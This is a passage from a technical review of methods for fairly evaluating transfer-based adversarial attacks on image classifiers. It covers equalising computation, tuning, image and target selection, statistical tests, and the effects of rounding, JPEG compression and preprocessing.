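Li and colleagues found the combined attack in TA-Bench by trying the possible combinations of the main input transformations and forms of momentum on ten surrogates. They used one transformed copy per step to limit computation. Combining more transformations generally made the attack stronger.

Adding SI or Admix to the best combination, however, weakened the attack. The victims' average accuracy rose from 42.42% to 43.12% with SI, and to 44.11% with Admix, which includes SI's scaling. Li and colleagues suggest that dropping patches and then scaling or blending the image changes it so much that it no longer resembles the surrogate's training images. They kept every technique at its default strength, so a milder version of Admix might still have helped.

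The search also narrowed the differences between forms of momentum. The best combinations with PI, NI and MI give practically equal results of 42.42%, 42.45% and 42.46%. When Zhao and colleagues ran PI and MI without other techniques at the same 8/255 budget, PI led by 9 points on DenseNet-121. Looking ahead may have much the same effect as random transformations, and so add little when combined with them. This is only a plausible reading, because the two studies used different models and iteration counts.

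Zhao and colleagues are more optimistic about testing techniques separately. When they added DI or MI to attacks from another category, the ranking within that category hardly changed. Adding one well-known technique is a milder test than adding five, which may be why they did not see the reversals reported in TA-Bench. An evaluator can cover both situations by reporting results for each technique alone, added to MI-FGSM, and added to the strongest combination available.

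### Comparing within a category

Wang and colleagues recommend comparing an attack mainly with others in its own category, and Zhao and colleagues organise their experiments that way. Momentum and resizing act on different parts of the procedure, so an attacker can use both and doesn't need to know which is better alone. DI and TI both transform the image, so a new attack of that type needs to be compared with them. The original TI paper did not compare it with DI, and Zhao and colleagues found TI consistently weaker than DI.

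Researchers categorize the same attack differently. Zhao and colleagues class VT as an input transformation, Wang and colleagues as a gradient-based attack, and Li and colleagues as a change to the gradient computation. Only the first classification would have led anyone to compare VT with DI. It is more reliable to compare an attack with every older one that uses the same technique, such as averaging over random copies, regardless of how the attack is classified.

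Within-category comparisons also don't show which attack is strongest overall for a given amount of computing. That requires comparing attacks across categories, and the candidates should include the strongest known combination.

### Layers, training data and extra models

Unlike other attacks, attacks on internal features have a setting for which layer to attack. Zhao and colleagues varied it for four such attacks on ResNet-50. The attacks always transferred best when they used a middle block of layers, and they did much worse with the last block than with the early ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the last layers are too specific to one model, and that the earliest capture only simple properties such as colour and texture. If one attack used the middle block and another the last, their results would be of little use for comparing the attacks themselves. The best layer on ResNet-50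 also has no exact counterpart in a transformer, so the evaluator has to choose again for each type of surrogate.

Generative attacks train a network to produce perturbations, which requires clean training images and adds an extra setting, the perturbation limit during training. For GAP, the earliest generative attack that Zhao and colleagues tested, varying that limit between 4 and 32 levels changed the success rate by about 25 points with the test-time limit fixed at 16. Training limits of 8 to 16 levels worked best regardless of the test-time limit.

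In their main results, generative attacks are the strongest overall, with CDA, for example, far ahead of DI on ViT. But four of the five generators were trained against ResNet-152, a deeper network than the ResNet-50 surrogate used for the other attacks, and each of those other attacks used only one core technique. TA-Bench gave its combined attack and the generators the same ResNet-152 and a budget of 8/255. The combined attack reduced the victims' average accuracy to 31.14%, compared with 52.91% for GAPF, the best generator.

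Access to more surrogates can matter as much as extra data. Wang and colleagues ran a basic attack on four convolutional networks at once and tested it on several victims. It fooled ViT on 32.2% of images and Swin on 65.3%, compared with 14.5% and 28.1% for MI-FGSM on ResNet-50 alone. These results support using several surrogates, but any new method for combining them has to beat the basic attack on the same four networks.

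The same care applies when an attack uses a second model less visibly. Liu, Guo and Gao (2026), in *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks*, propose BMAT, which learns a good starting perturbation and then runs an ordinary attack from it. The first stage adjusts the ResNet-50 surrogate's weights while building the perturbation, and uses a second network, Inception-v3, to evaluate the result. Two of the ten victims are adversarially trained versions of Inception-v3. Comparing BMAT with an attack that uses only ResNet-50 therefore measures the combined effect of the method, the second model and the extra stage of computation. Running the simpler attack on both networks, with as many gradient computations as BMAT needs, would separate the effect of the method from the other two.

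### Targeted attacks

Targeted attacks need far more iterations than untargeted ones because they have to reach one particular class, on a model whose boundaries the attacker cannot see. Wang and colleagues allow them 300 iterations, compared with 10 for untargeted attacks. An evaluator who gave targeted attacks only 10 would mostly measure how quickly each attack makes early progress.

The loss affects how much the extra steps help. The usual cross-entropy loss is $-\log p_t$, where $p_t$ is the surrogate's probability for the chosen class. Its derivative with respect to that class's logit is $p_t - 1$, which approaches zero as the surrogate becomes certain of the class. The Logit attack raises the logit itself, so its loss does not flatten out, and it is designed to run for 300 iterations.

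Extra iterations do not help every attack. In the targeted tests by Zhao and colleagues, the success rates of MI and NI stayed below 3% at every iteration count and declined after peaking, while PI kept improving and reached 9.4% on average.

Older attacks should get the longer run too. Wang and colleagues gave 300 iterations to several attacks that other researchers had designed for untargeted use. One of them, L2T, learns which combination of transformations to apply at each step. On average, it makes the seven unprotected victim models output the chosen label 77.6% of the time. The best transformation attack designed for targeted use, Everywhere, averages only 54.0%, although Wang and colleagues write that attacks designed for targeted use generally do better. L2T's advantage would not have shown up if it had been stopped after 10 steps.

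The number of gradients an attack computes per image is its number of steps times the number of copies per step. An attack with 300 steps and five copies computes 1,500 gradients per image, or 1.5 million for 1,000 images. A ten-step attack with one copy computes 10,000 for the same images.

### What to equalise

"Equal settings" can mean equal iterations, equal gradient computations, equal running time, or equal opportunity to tune each attack. The attack that wins under one definition can lose under another. In the invented example below, attack M uses momentum and computes one gradient per step, while attack D averages gradients over five copies of the input per step.

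| Gradients per image | 10 | 50 | 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack M | 58% (10 steps) | 54% (50 steps) | 50% (250 steps) |
| Attack D | 30% (2 steps) | 62% (10 steps) | 74% (50 steps) |

D wins by 4 points when each attack uses ten steps, but M wins by 28 points when each uses ten gradients. When each attack runs at its best setting, D wins by 16 points.

Giving both attacks the same number of iterations is easy and matches how most papers describe their attacks. The comparison is fair when both attacks do the same amount of computation per iteration. Otherwise it favours the attack that does more, here D, which computes five times as many gradients per iteration.

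Equalising gradient computations is the best way to find out whether a new idea works, because it removes the advantage of computing more. The result also doesn't depend on the hardware. The number should be a maximum, like the limit of 2,000 passes in AttackBench, and attacks should be allowed to use fewer. If M had to use all 50 gradients in the middle column, it would score 54% rather than the 58% it reaches after 10. Gradient counts leave out other work, though, such as training a generator or running a second network to transform the image. One-off preparation should also be counted separately from the steps. FIA, in the version Zhao and colleagues tested, averages gradients over 30 masked copies of the clean image to find its important features. It does this only once because the clean image never changes, so 50 steps take about 80 gradients.

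Running time includes all of that and is what an attacker actually spends. It also reflects how much of the work can run in parallel. A graphics processor can often handle several copies at once, but each step has to wait for the previous one, so ten steps of five copies may finish sooner than 50 steps of one copy. However, times depend on the hardware, the batch size and the quality of the code, so another team may not be able to reproduce the ranking. Generators are harder to compare because they need long training but then only one pass per image. If training took as much computation as a million gradients, a generator would use less total computation than a 250-gradient attack only after about 4,000 images.

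Running each attack at its best setting suits questions about security, because an attacker with no time limit will not stop at 10 steps, and a victim model that resists only weakly tuned attacks is not safe. However, this approach can hide the fact that one attack needs 25 times as much computation as another, and it favors whichever attack was tuned more carefully.

What to hold equal should depend on the claim. A comparison meant to show that a technique improves transfer should give each attack the same number of gradient computations. One meant to show that an attack is faster should use running time, and one meant to show that an attack is the strongest should use each attack's best setting and report the computation it needed. A plot of success against gradient computations works for the first and last claims. Wang and colleagues urge authors to report computation but give no running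 times for their own benchmark, so readers cannot tell from its tables how much of an attack's lead came from extra computation.

### Tuning without the final victims

An evaluator should tune each attack's settings on a model that is not one of the victims in the final test. A transfer attacker cannot try settings on the victim, so settings tuned there give a success rate that the attacker could not expect to achieve. Tuning on the victim also favours attacks with more settings to adjust. Choosing the iteration count from a victim's curve of success rate against iterations is also tuning on the victim.

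An attack tested at many settings can appear stronger than a rival tested at one, purely by chance. Suppose 20 versions of an attack all have a true success rate of 50%, and an evaluator measures each on 1,000 images, giving a standard error of about 1.6 points. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 20 measured rates would average about 53%, while an equally strong rival tested once at its default setting would average 50%. Using the same images for every version reduces this gap because the errors tend to be correlated.

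Zhao and colleagues chose their iteration counts and attacked layer from experiments on some of the same networks that appear in their final results. The risk is small because they picked from a few coarse options and applied one choice to a whole category. Searching over many fine settings of a single attack would carry more risk.

In TA-Bench, Li and colleagues separated tuning from testing more fully by reserving 500 images for tuning. But the benchmark's main results come from the same ten networks that they tuned on, so only their later test on 15 other victim models shows how well the settings carry over to unfamiliar ones.

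A comparison that follows this approach needs three separate groups of models: surrogates, victims for tuning and victims for the final test. Each attack should get the same number of trials, and the report should include the range of settings tried. If there is not enough computing time to tune every attack, running them all at their published defaults is better than tuning only the new one, provided they all use the same number of copies.

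## Choosing the images and estimating the uncertainty

Two evaluators can use the same attack, settings and models and still report different scores because they attacked different images. A model may change its label for some images after almost any disturbance but keep it for others under strong attacks. Even when two attacks are tested on the same images, a small difference between their scores may be due to chance.

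### How far the images move the score

Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of image choice in *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*. They started from the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set and kept the 19,025 that seven networks all labelled correctly. The networks were AlexNet, SqueezeNet, VGG-16, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and two vision transformers, ViT-B and ViT-L. They attacked the images on each network with PGD, MI-FGSM and the Carlini–Wagner attack, and tested the resulting adversarial examples on the other six. PGD and MI-FGSM had a budget of 38/255, more than twice the usual 16/255.

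They then drew 1,000 of these images at random, a common sample size in published work, and repeated the draw 10,000 times. The lowest and highest transfer rates for the same attack and models differed by up to 12.5 percentage points. The lowest and highest values of the average perturbation needed differed by up to 1.01 in L2 norm and 8/255 in L∞ norm.

The 12.5 points separate the highest and lowest of 10,000 draws, so they exaggerate how much two papers are likely to differ. At a true transfer rate of 50%, a random sample of 1,000 has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and the extremes of 10,000 draws should lie nearly eight standard errors apart, or about 12 points. Two evaluators drawing one sample each would typically differ by about 2 points, which is still as large as many published leads.

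A non-random sample can distort the results more. Ozbulak and colleagues added ordinary noise to the images or changed their contrast, and classed an image as fragile if this changed at least one network's prediction. This gave 9,615 fragile images and 9,410 hard ones. The table shows PGD's transfer rates.

| Surrogate → victim | All images | Fragile images | Hard images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 → VGG-16 | 34% | 53% | 17% |
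| ResNet-50 → VGG-16 | 32% | 51% | 15% |
| ViT-B → VGG-16 | 20% | 34% | 6% |
| ResNet-50 → SqueezeNet | 43% | 71% | 17% |
| ViT-B → ViT-L | 45% | 59% | 30% |

Adversarial images made on ResNet-50 fool VGG-16 more than three times as often in the fragile half as in the hard half. The three surrogates tested on VGG-16 still rank in the same order in both halves, so comparing surrogates on the same images is much more reliable than the raw rates suggest. Comparisons across victims are less stable. The success rate from ResNet-50 to SqueezeNet is 12 points higher than from ViT-B to ViT-L on fragile images, but 13 points lower on hard ones. The weakest networks largely determine which images count as fragile, since Gaussian noise changes SqueezeNet's label on 36% of the images and ResNet-50's on only 6%.

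### Predicting which images are easy to attack

Attacking every image on every model takes a lot of computation, so Ozbulak and colleagues looked for a quicker way to predict which images would transfer. One of the best predictors was the model's second-highest probability on the clean image divided by its highest. An image with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.40 has a ratio of 0.8 and is probably close to a decision boundary. The ratio's correlation with the number of surrogate–victim pairs in which an image transferred was 0.58 for PGD, 0.57 for Carlini–Wagner and 0.42 for MI-FGSM.

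To address this, they remove the images with the highest and lowest ratios before sampling. This reduced the largest gap in transfer rates from 12.5 to 7.6 points and the gap in average L2 perturbation from 1.01 to 0.71. They also published a list of the fragile images.

The improvement in transfer rates is weaker evidence for trimming than it looks. When each image counts as a success or a failure, the spread between random samples depends only on the average rate, the sample size and the size of the collection, not on how varied the images are. Trimming can therefore reduce the spread only by moving the average rate away from 50%, or by leaving so few images that the samples overlap heavily. Running every attack on the same published list of images improves a comparison more than trimming does.

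Liang, Liu and Pun (2026), in *OTI*, predict how easy an image is to attack without consulting a classifier. Their measure, object texture intensity, is

$$\mathrm{OTI}(x) = \frac{1}{CHW}\,\big\| \mathrm{object}(x) \odot (f * x) \big\|_1 ,$$

where $C$, $H$ and $W$ are the image's number of colour channels, height and width. The Sobel filter $f$ picks out edges and texture, and $\mathrm{object}(x)$ is a mask equal to 1 on the main object and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying the two pixel by pixel leaves only the object's texture. A low score means a small or smooth object, which should be easier to attack. Among photographs of harps, for instance, those that resisted an attack typically showed larger harps. The authors call the measure model-free, although in their ImageNet tests a neural network finds the object.

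They ranked all 50,000 validation images by this score and ran six transfer attacks at 10/255, with ResNet-50 or ViT-B/16 as the surrogate and eight undefended victims. Choosing the 10% of images with the lowest scores raised the average success rate by 13.39% over random choice. For targeted attacks at 16/255, the gain was 6.79%. Object size alone predicted success better than texture alone in most cases, and the combined score predicted it better than either.

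These figures come from a single run, and Liang and colleagues do not state that they removed images the victims already mislabelled. Small, faint objects are harder to classify even without an attack. Suppose a victim mislabels 20% of all clean images and 40% of the low-scoring ones, and an attack fools it on 60% of the remaining images in each group. If the images it already mislabelled stay mislabelled and count as successes, the success rate is 68% overall and 76% on the low-scoring images, and the 8-point difference is due entirely to the victim's natural errors.

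Which images are easy to attack also depends on the surrogate. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, two attacks had average transfer rates of 7.21% and 19.52%. When an attacker could use whichever surrogate and attack worked on each image, the average rate rose to 96.37%. Adversarial examples made with different surrogates fooled the detectors on different images, so any single ranking of images by difficulty is approximate.

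### What the clean-correct subset equalises, and what it hides

The 19,025 images form a clean-correct subset, meaning that every model in the comparison labels them correctly before any attack. All victim models therefore start with no errors on the same images. The success rate is also the same whether it is computed over all these images or only over those the victim classified correctly before the attack.

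The subset of images that every model labels correctly shrinks as evaluators add models. If seven models each labelled 80% of images correctly, 21% of the images would remain if their mistakes were independent, and 80% would remain if they all failed on the same images. Ozbulak and colleagues kept 38%. A single weak model can account for much of such a loss. AlexNet labels only about 57% of the validation images correctly, so an evaluation that includes it can keep at most about 57% of them.

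Some classes lose more images than others. Zhao and colleagues wanted five images per class for their subset, but several classes had fewer than five that qualified.

The remaining images are easy for models to classify and tend to be harder to attack, so using only these images can change which attack ranks first. In the invented example below, a victim model labels 800 images correctly, but other models in the comparison mislabel 300 of them.

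| Images the victim labels correctly | Fooled by attack A | Fooled by attack B |
|---|---|---|
| 500 that every other model also labels correctly | 200 (40%) | 190 (38%) |
| 300 that at least one other model mislabels | 210 (70%) | 240 (80%) |
| All 800 | 410 (51%) | 430 (54%) |

On the clean-correct subset, A leads by 2 points, but B leads by 2.5 points on all the images the victim labels correctly. The subset is better for comparing victims, but an evaluator comparing attacks on one victim should also report success on all the images that victim labels correctly. An evaluator who has saved each model's labels can recalculate both scores after adding a model, without rerunning the attacks.

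### When the wrong label is nearly right

An untargeted attack succeeds if a photograph of one dog breed receives the label of another. ImageNet makes such successes easy because it has well over a hundred classes of dogs and their relatives. In a companion study, *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) examined the wrong labels that the seven networks gave to 289,244 transferred examples from PGD and Carlini–Wagner. They used ImageNet's class hierarchy to check whether each wrong label belonged to the same group as the true one.

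| Group of the clean image | Classes in the group | Wrong label from the same group | Expected if wrong labels were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canines | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
| Wheeled vehicles | 43 | 58.6% | 4.2% |
| Aircraft | 4 | 15.4% | 0.3% |

The last column assumes that each of the 999 wrong labels is equally likely. Overall, 71.1% of the examples received a label that was among the victim model's five most likely for the clean image. (That figure is from the paper's table; the count in its text gives 74.6%.) Canine photographs made up 13% of the source images but 18% of the transferred examples, so a test set with many dogs will also raise the success rate.

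Ozbulak and colleagues argue that many untargeted successes are plausible misclassifications. They stopped each attack at its first success, which probably overstates the proportion for a full-strength attack. An image that has barely crossed a decision boundary usually lands in a neighbouring class, but an attack that uses its whole budget can push it further. CDA, for example, causes almost every image to be classified as "harp". Zhao and colleagues found that errors from momentum and input-transformation attacks were spread evenly over the classes, while other types of attack more often produced textured classes such as "brain coral" and "jigsaw puzzle". Evenly spread errors could still be mostly plausible misclassifications, since every class has neighbours.

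Suppose one attack succeeds on 60% of images, with 70% of its errors inside the true label's group, and another succeeds on 50%, with 40% of its errors inside. The first attack moves only 18% of all images to a different group, while the second moves 30%. Whether errors within the group should count depends on the use. Confusing two dog breeds is a failure for software that identifies breeds, but it hardly matters for a camera that only has to detect animals.

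### Choosing the target class

Targeted attacks avoid these lenient successes, but their scores depend on which target labels the evaluator chooses. *Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment* (2021) notes, for example, that a cat is easier to turn into a dog than into an airplane. In its experiments, random target classes made the transfer results fluctuate so much that the details were hard to see. It describes choosing the target by ranking as an alternative.

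Choosing the target class at a fixed rank in the model's predictions makes the difficulty more uniform but changes what the score measures. If the target is always the model's second choice for the clean image, the attack only has to cause a mistake the model was already close to making, as most successful untargeted attacks do. Random targets are harder to reach and better represent an attacker who needs one particular label. Either way, the evaluator should use the same list of image–target pairs for every attack.

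When an attack failed on the surrogate, Ozbulak and colleagues chose another random target class, up to five times per image. This suited their aim of producing many examples, but it would inflate a targeted success rate. If each target had an independent 10% chance of success, at least one of five attempts would succeed 41% of the time.

The class of the clean image matters too. *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target Models Have No Label Space Overlap?* (2021) found that targeted success varied strongly with the starting class, and that the best starting class for one target was not the best for another. Taking the same number of images from each class prevents one class from dominating the overall score. For example, Idika and Akturk (2021) used 50 images from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes in *Attack-Centric Approach for Evaluating Transferability of Adversarial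 Samples in Machine Learning Models*. But 50 images per class are too few to compare classes, since a 50% success rate within one class would be uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way.

### Intervals and paired tests

If an attack fools a victim on a share $p$ of $N$ randomly chosen images, the standard error of that share is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}} ,$$

and the 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side. For 75% on 1,000 images, the standard error is 1.37 points and the interval is 75% ± 2.7 points. With 5,000 images it narrows to ±1.2 points, and with 100 it widens to ±8.5.

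Zhao and colleagues tested only 100 images per attack on Google Cloud Vision because of the cost. DI scored 65%, TI 62% and VT 61%, but these differences are far too small to rank the three attacks. The gap between PGD at 55% and GAPF, a generative attack, at 94% is large enough to trust.

The standard error formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. If an attack fools a model on none of 500 images, the calculated standard error is zero, although the true rate could be as high as about 0.6%. The Wilson interval, which standard statistics software provides, works better in these cases. In the benchmark by Yu and colleagues, PGD fooled all 18 models with five of 5,000 images, a rate of 0.1% with a Wilson interval of 0.04% to 0.23%.

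Two attacks with success rates of 75% and 73% on 1,000 images have overlapping confidence intervals, but we can't tell from the overlap whether the difference is real. If both attacks ran on the same images, only the images where one succeeds and the other fails help determine which is better. The table shows two hypothetical cases that produce these same rates.

| Number of images | Few disagreements | Many disagreements |
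|---|---|---|
| Both attacks succeed | 710 | 590 |
| Only A succeeds | 40 | 160 |
| Only B succeeds | 20 | 140 |
| Neither succeeds | 230 | 110 |
| A's lead, with 95% interval | 2 points (0.5 to 3.5) | 2 points (−1.4 to 5.4) |
| McNemar's test | p ≈ 0.01 | p ≈ 0.25 |

McNemar's test treats each disagreement as a coin toss. If $b$ images fall only to A and $c$ only to B, it calculates

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} .$$

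A split of 40 to 20 gives a statistic of 6.67, and equally strong attacks would produce a split at least that uneven in about 1% of tests. A split of 160 to 140 gives 1.33, which equally strong attacks would match or exceed in about 25% of tests. With fewer than about 25 disagreements, an exact binomial test is safer.

Readers can run this test only if the evaluator has published the result for each image, because they cannot work out the number of disagreements from the two success rates alone. At 75% and 73%, the attacks could disagree on anywhere from 20 to 520 of the 1,000 images.

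Comparing many attacks also produces false positives. Ten attacks form 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally strong, about two pairs would pass the usual threshold of p < 0.05. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of pairs, which lowers it to about 0.001, so the 40-to-20 split would no longer pass.

### Variation between images, seeds and victims

The intervals above describe how the score might vary with a different sample of images. Many attacks also make random choices, such as how to resize the image, so rerunning them with another random seed gives a slightly different score. Zhao and colleagues repeated their experiments five times on 1,000 images. Sixteen attacks gave identical results because they make no random choices. The other seven had standard deviations of 0.1 to 1.3 percentage points.

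These small deviations measure only the variation between seeds, so the scores may be less precise as estimates for other images. An attack with no seed variation and a 75% success rate on 1,000 images still has an interval of ±2.7 points. Averaging five seeds cuts the largest of those deviations from 1.3 to about 0.6 points, but leaves the uncertainty from the images unchanged because every run uses the same 1,000 images.

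A claim about unprotected models in general also has to allow for the choice of victims. In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) separate variation across victims from variation across images when testing whether DI's resizing and padding improves transfer. They used 1,000 ImageNet images, five seeds and four undefended victims. They calculated intervals with a paired bootstrap, which repeatedly draws images at random with replacement, keeps both attacks' results for each image together, and recalculates the difference. For a claim about victims in general, they drew victims instead of images. The table gives DI's effect in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

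| Surrogate | Smallest effect on one victim | Largest effect on one victim | Average, resampling victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | +16.0 (13.6 to 18.5) | +19.3 (16.5 to 22.1) | +18.0 (16.7 to 19.1) |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | −6.1 (−8.1 to −4.2) | −19.0 (−21.6 to −16.4) | −12.1 (−16.9 to −7.2) |

DI helps with the standard surrogate and hurts with the hardened one. In the second row, the harm varies so much between victims that the average is a poor guide to the effect on any one of them, and Jiang and Chen claim only that the direction is consistent. The narrow interval for the average in the first row calls for some caution, because resampling four similar values can only give an average within their range, however different a fifth victim might be.

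Related tests also provide less evidence than their number suggests. Jiang and Chen added DI to ten attacks on the standard surrogate, with Swin-B as the victim, and it helped nine of them. Ten fair coins would split at least that unevenly only about 2% of the time. But the ten attacks shared images, models and much of their method, so their results were not independent. If the average correlation between $k$ results is $\bar\rho$, they are worth about

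$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.127, the ten attacks count as 4.7. Only four of the ten had an individual interval that excluded zero, although the pooled effect, a gain of 0.8 points, was still distinguishable from zero. By the same formula, seven victims whose results have a correlation of 0.5 would count as fewer than two. An evaluator with so few independent victims should show the result for each one and limit the conclusion to models like them.

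These intervals do not account for differences in software. Jiang and Chen used two public libraries to run MI-FGSM on a standard ResNet-50, tested the adversarial examples on Swin-B, and obtained success rates of 40.9% and 23.9%. The libraries differ in their default number of steps, step size and image preprocessing. The resulting 17-point gap is several times wider than the uncertainty from sampling 1,000 images.

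## Running the images through the victim as it is deployed

Many evaluators pass adversarial images to the victim as arrays of floating-point numbers, but a deployed classifier receives an image file, so the attacker has to round the pixel values and save them. The classifier's software then resizes, crops and normalises the image before the network processes it. These steps can weaken the perturbation, and they weaken some attacks far more than others. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend saving adversarial examples in a standard format, such as PNG or JPG, before testing transfer.

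### Rounding to whole brightness levels

An 8-bit image stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, but an attack usually computes with fractional values. The table shows what happens to a pixel whose clean value is 120.

| Value after the attack | Intended change | Saved by rounding to nearest | Saved by truncating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120.4 | +0.4 | 120 (no change) | 120 (no change) |
| 120.6 | +0.6 | 121 (+1) | 120 (no change) |
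| 119.6 | −0.4 | 120 (no change) | 119 (−1) |
| 135.6 | +15.6 | 136 (+16) | 135 (+15) |

Rounding to the nearest level removes every change smaller than half a level. Truncating drops the digits after the decimal point, which darkens the image slightly and treats positive and negative changes differently. NumPy truncates when it converts fractions to 8-bit integers, so the evaluator has to round first. *DMS* (2024) proposes using the gradient to choose the whole number that helps the attack.

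Rounding hardly affects an attack with a large budget. If I-FGSM takes ten steps of 1.6 levels, a pixel that moves at every step ends a multiple of 3.2 levels from its clean value, and rounding shifts it by at most 0.4. Carlini and Wagner's untargeted attack on Inception v3 makes much smaller changes. Its average Euclidean distance of 0.32 corresponds to a root-mean-square change of 0.16 levels. If every value changed by that amount, rounding to the nearest level would restore the clean image.

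*Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (Bu, Duan and colleagues, 2019) measured this loss for 20 publicly available tools and found some loss in 14. The table gives results for six attacks on ImageNet networks, using 100 images. MBIM is the momentum attack MI-FGSM, and L-BFGS is the optimisation method that Szegedy and colleagues used in 2013.

| Attack | Success before rounding | Success after rounding |
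|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method (I-FGSM) | 100% | 100% |
| MBIM | 100% | 100% |
| JSMA | 96% | 96% |
| L-BFGS | 100% | 77% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 23% |
| Carlini–Wagner (Euclidean) | 100% | 10% |

The table shows how much each attack lost, but it can't be used to rank them, because the tools attacked different networks and DeepFool had the easier, untargeted goal. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) explains the pattern. An attack that minimises distortion stops just past the decision boundary, so rounding can push the image back to the side of the correct label.

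The 10% is also lower than the Carlini–Wagner attack can achieve. Carlini and Wagner report all their success rates after rounding, and when rounding spoils an image, they can repair it with a greedy search that changes one pixel value at a time. This repair step probably explains why they report 100% on the same type of network while Bu and colleagues report 10%.

These rates are all for the attacked model itself, so they matter most for measuring aggressiveness. An evaluator searching for the smallest successful change should test rounded images, because an 8-bit file cannot store a change of 0.3 levels. When Bu and colleagues tested the Foolbox library, it by default moved each finished adversarial image back towards the clean one to find the decision boundary. This can leave even I-FGSM with fractional changes, which rounding may also undo.

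Rounding can also make a perturbation exceed its budget. A limit of 0.03 on a scale of 0 to 1 is 7.65 8-bit levels, so a pixel at the limit rounds to a change of 8. Setting the limit to a whole number of levels avoids this.

### Saving as PNG or JPEG

PNG is lossless, so it preserves the rounded values. JPEG divides the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and represents each block as a sum of coarse and fine patterns. It then divides the strength of each pattern by a fixed divisor and rounds the result. Suppose the divisor is 20 and a pattern in the clean image has a strength of 40. If the attack raises the strength to 47, JPEG stores 47/20 as 2, which decodes to 40 and removes the change. If the attack raises it to 52, JPEG stores 3, which decodes to 60, so the change grows from 12 to 20. Lower quality settings use larger divisors, especially for fine patterns, so they tend to remove noise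 that varies from pixel to pixel.

Compression can change which attack looks stronger. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports a classifier's accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet images after attack and compression. In the table, a lower PSNR means heavier compression, and lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| PSNR after JPEG | FGSM, ε = 10 | FGSM, ε = 20 | I-FGSM, ε = 15 |
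|---|---|---|---|
| 31 dB | 26.0% | 28.3% | 3.1% |
| 28 dB | 31.9% | 28.3% | 22.9% |
| 25 dB | 45.7% | 31.7% | 45.2% |
| 23 dB | 41.5% | 36.1% | 39.3% |

Under the lightest compression, I-FGSM is the strongest attack by about 23 points. At 25 dB, it only equals FGSM with a smaller budget, and FGSM at ε = 20 is well ahead. But compression at 25 dB is severe. It causes a root-mean-square change of about 14 levels, which is comparable to the perturbations.

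Accuracy falls again for two of the three attacks at 23 dB. *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (2017) found a similar turning point on small photographs and traffic signs, and suggests that the distortions from heavy compression themselves confuse the model. In the same experiments, DeepFool's success rate fell most steeply when the images were first saved at quality 100, the lightest compression setting. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016) also found that JPEG often reversed small FGSM perturbations but not larger ones.

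More recent work also finds large differences between attacks. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) tested attacks that query the victim to make it label photographs of cats as dogs. Images from ECLIPSE and the L∞ version of Square Attack survived JPEG much more often than images from the other attacks, and very few from SimBA survived. Even attacks designed for JPEG can have trouble with it. In *Improving the JPEG-resistance of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition by Interpolation Smoothing* (2024), an attack that simulated JPEG at quality 25 overfitted to that setting.

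These results mostly concern attacks on a single network or on other kinds of images, so they don't reliably predict how much JPEG reduces transfer between ImageNet models. An evaluator can use PNG for the main test and repeat it with JPEG at two or three stated quality settings. Compressing the clean images in the same way shows how many errors JPEG causes without an attack.

### Resizing, cropping and normalising

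Each victim model expects a particular input size. For ResNet-50, TA-Bench's standard procedure resizes the image to 256 × 256 pixels and keeps the central 224 × 224. The crop discards about 23% of the image, along with any perturbation in that part.

Resizing weakens perturbations that alternate from pixel to pixel more than it weakens smooth ones. The usual bilinear method computes each new pixel as a weighted average of its neighbours in the original image. A new pixel halfway between changes of +16 and −16 therefore receives no change, while one between two changes of +16 receives the full +16.

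Li and colleagues found that earlier studies often fed adversarial images directly into the victims or only resized them first. For I-FGSM images built on ResNet-50 at 8/255, restoring each victim's own pre-processing raised average accuracy from 86.16% to 87.79%. The error rate fell from 13.84% to 12.21%, so the attack succeeded nearly an eighth less often. Li and colleagues saw similar drops with other surrogates and attacks. They advise attackers to resize images for the surrogate without cropping them, since the victim's procedure is unknown. Cropping would also leave the edges of the image unperturbed, because the surrogate's gradient there would be zero.

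Zhao and colleagues did not pre-process adversarial images because they treat input pre-processing as a type of defence, so their test measures something different from TA-Bench's. They prepared clean images at 299 × 299 pixels for Inception-v3 and 224 × 224 for the other models, so an adversarial image built on ResNet-50 must either be enlarged for Inception-v3 or enter it at an unusual size. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Inception-v3's complex architecture makes it hard to fool, but part of its resistance could come from this size mismatch. Wang and colleagues reduce all their images to 224 × 224, which avoids resizing between models but gives Inception-v3 smaller images than it was designed for. Testing the same victim at both sizes, on clean and adversarial images, would show how much the size matters.

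Normalising converts brightness levels to the scale on which the model was trained. It does not weaken the perturbation, but doing it wrong can change the budget. Bu and colleagues list three formulas used for ImageNet models, where $i$ is the brightness level.

| Model and software | Formula | A change of 16 levels becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 in the attack tool ZOO | $i/255 - 0.5$ | 0.063 |
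| Inception v3 in Keras | $2i/255 - 1$ | 0.125 |
| VGG and ResNet in Keras | $i - \text{mean}$ | 16 |

If an evaluator applies a limit of 0.063 after normalising images for the Keras version of Inception v3, the limit allows a change of only 8 brightness levels. With the third formula, the same limit allows 0.063 levels, and rounding removes the whole perturbation. The safest check is to reload the saved files, measure the largest change from each clean image in brightness levels, and test clean accuracy with the same software.

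### Commercial services

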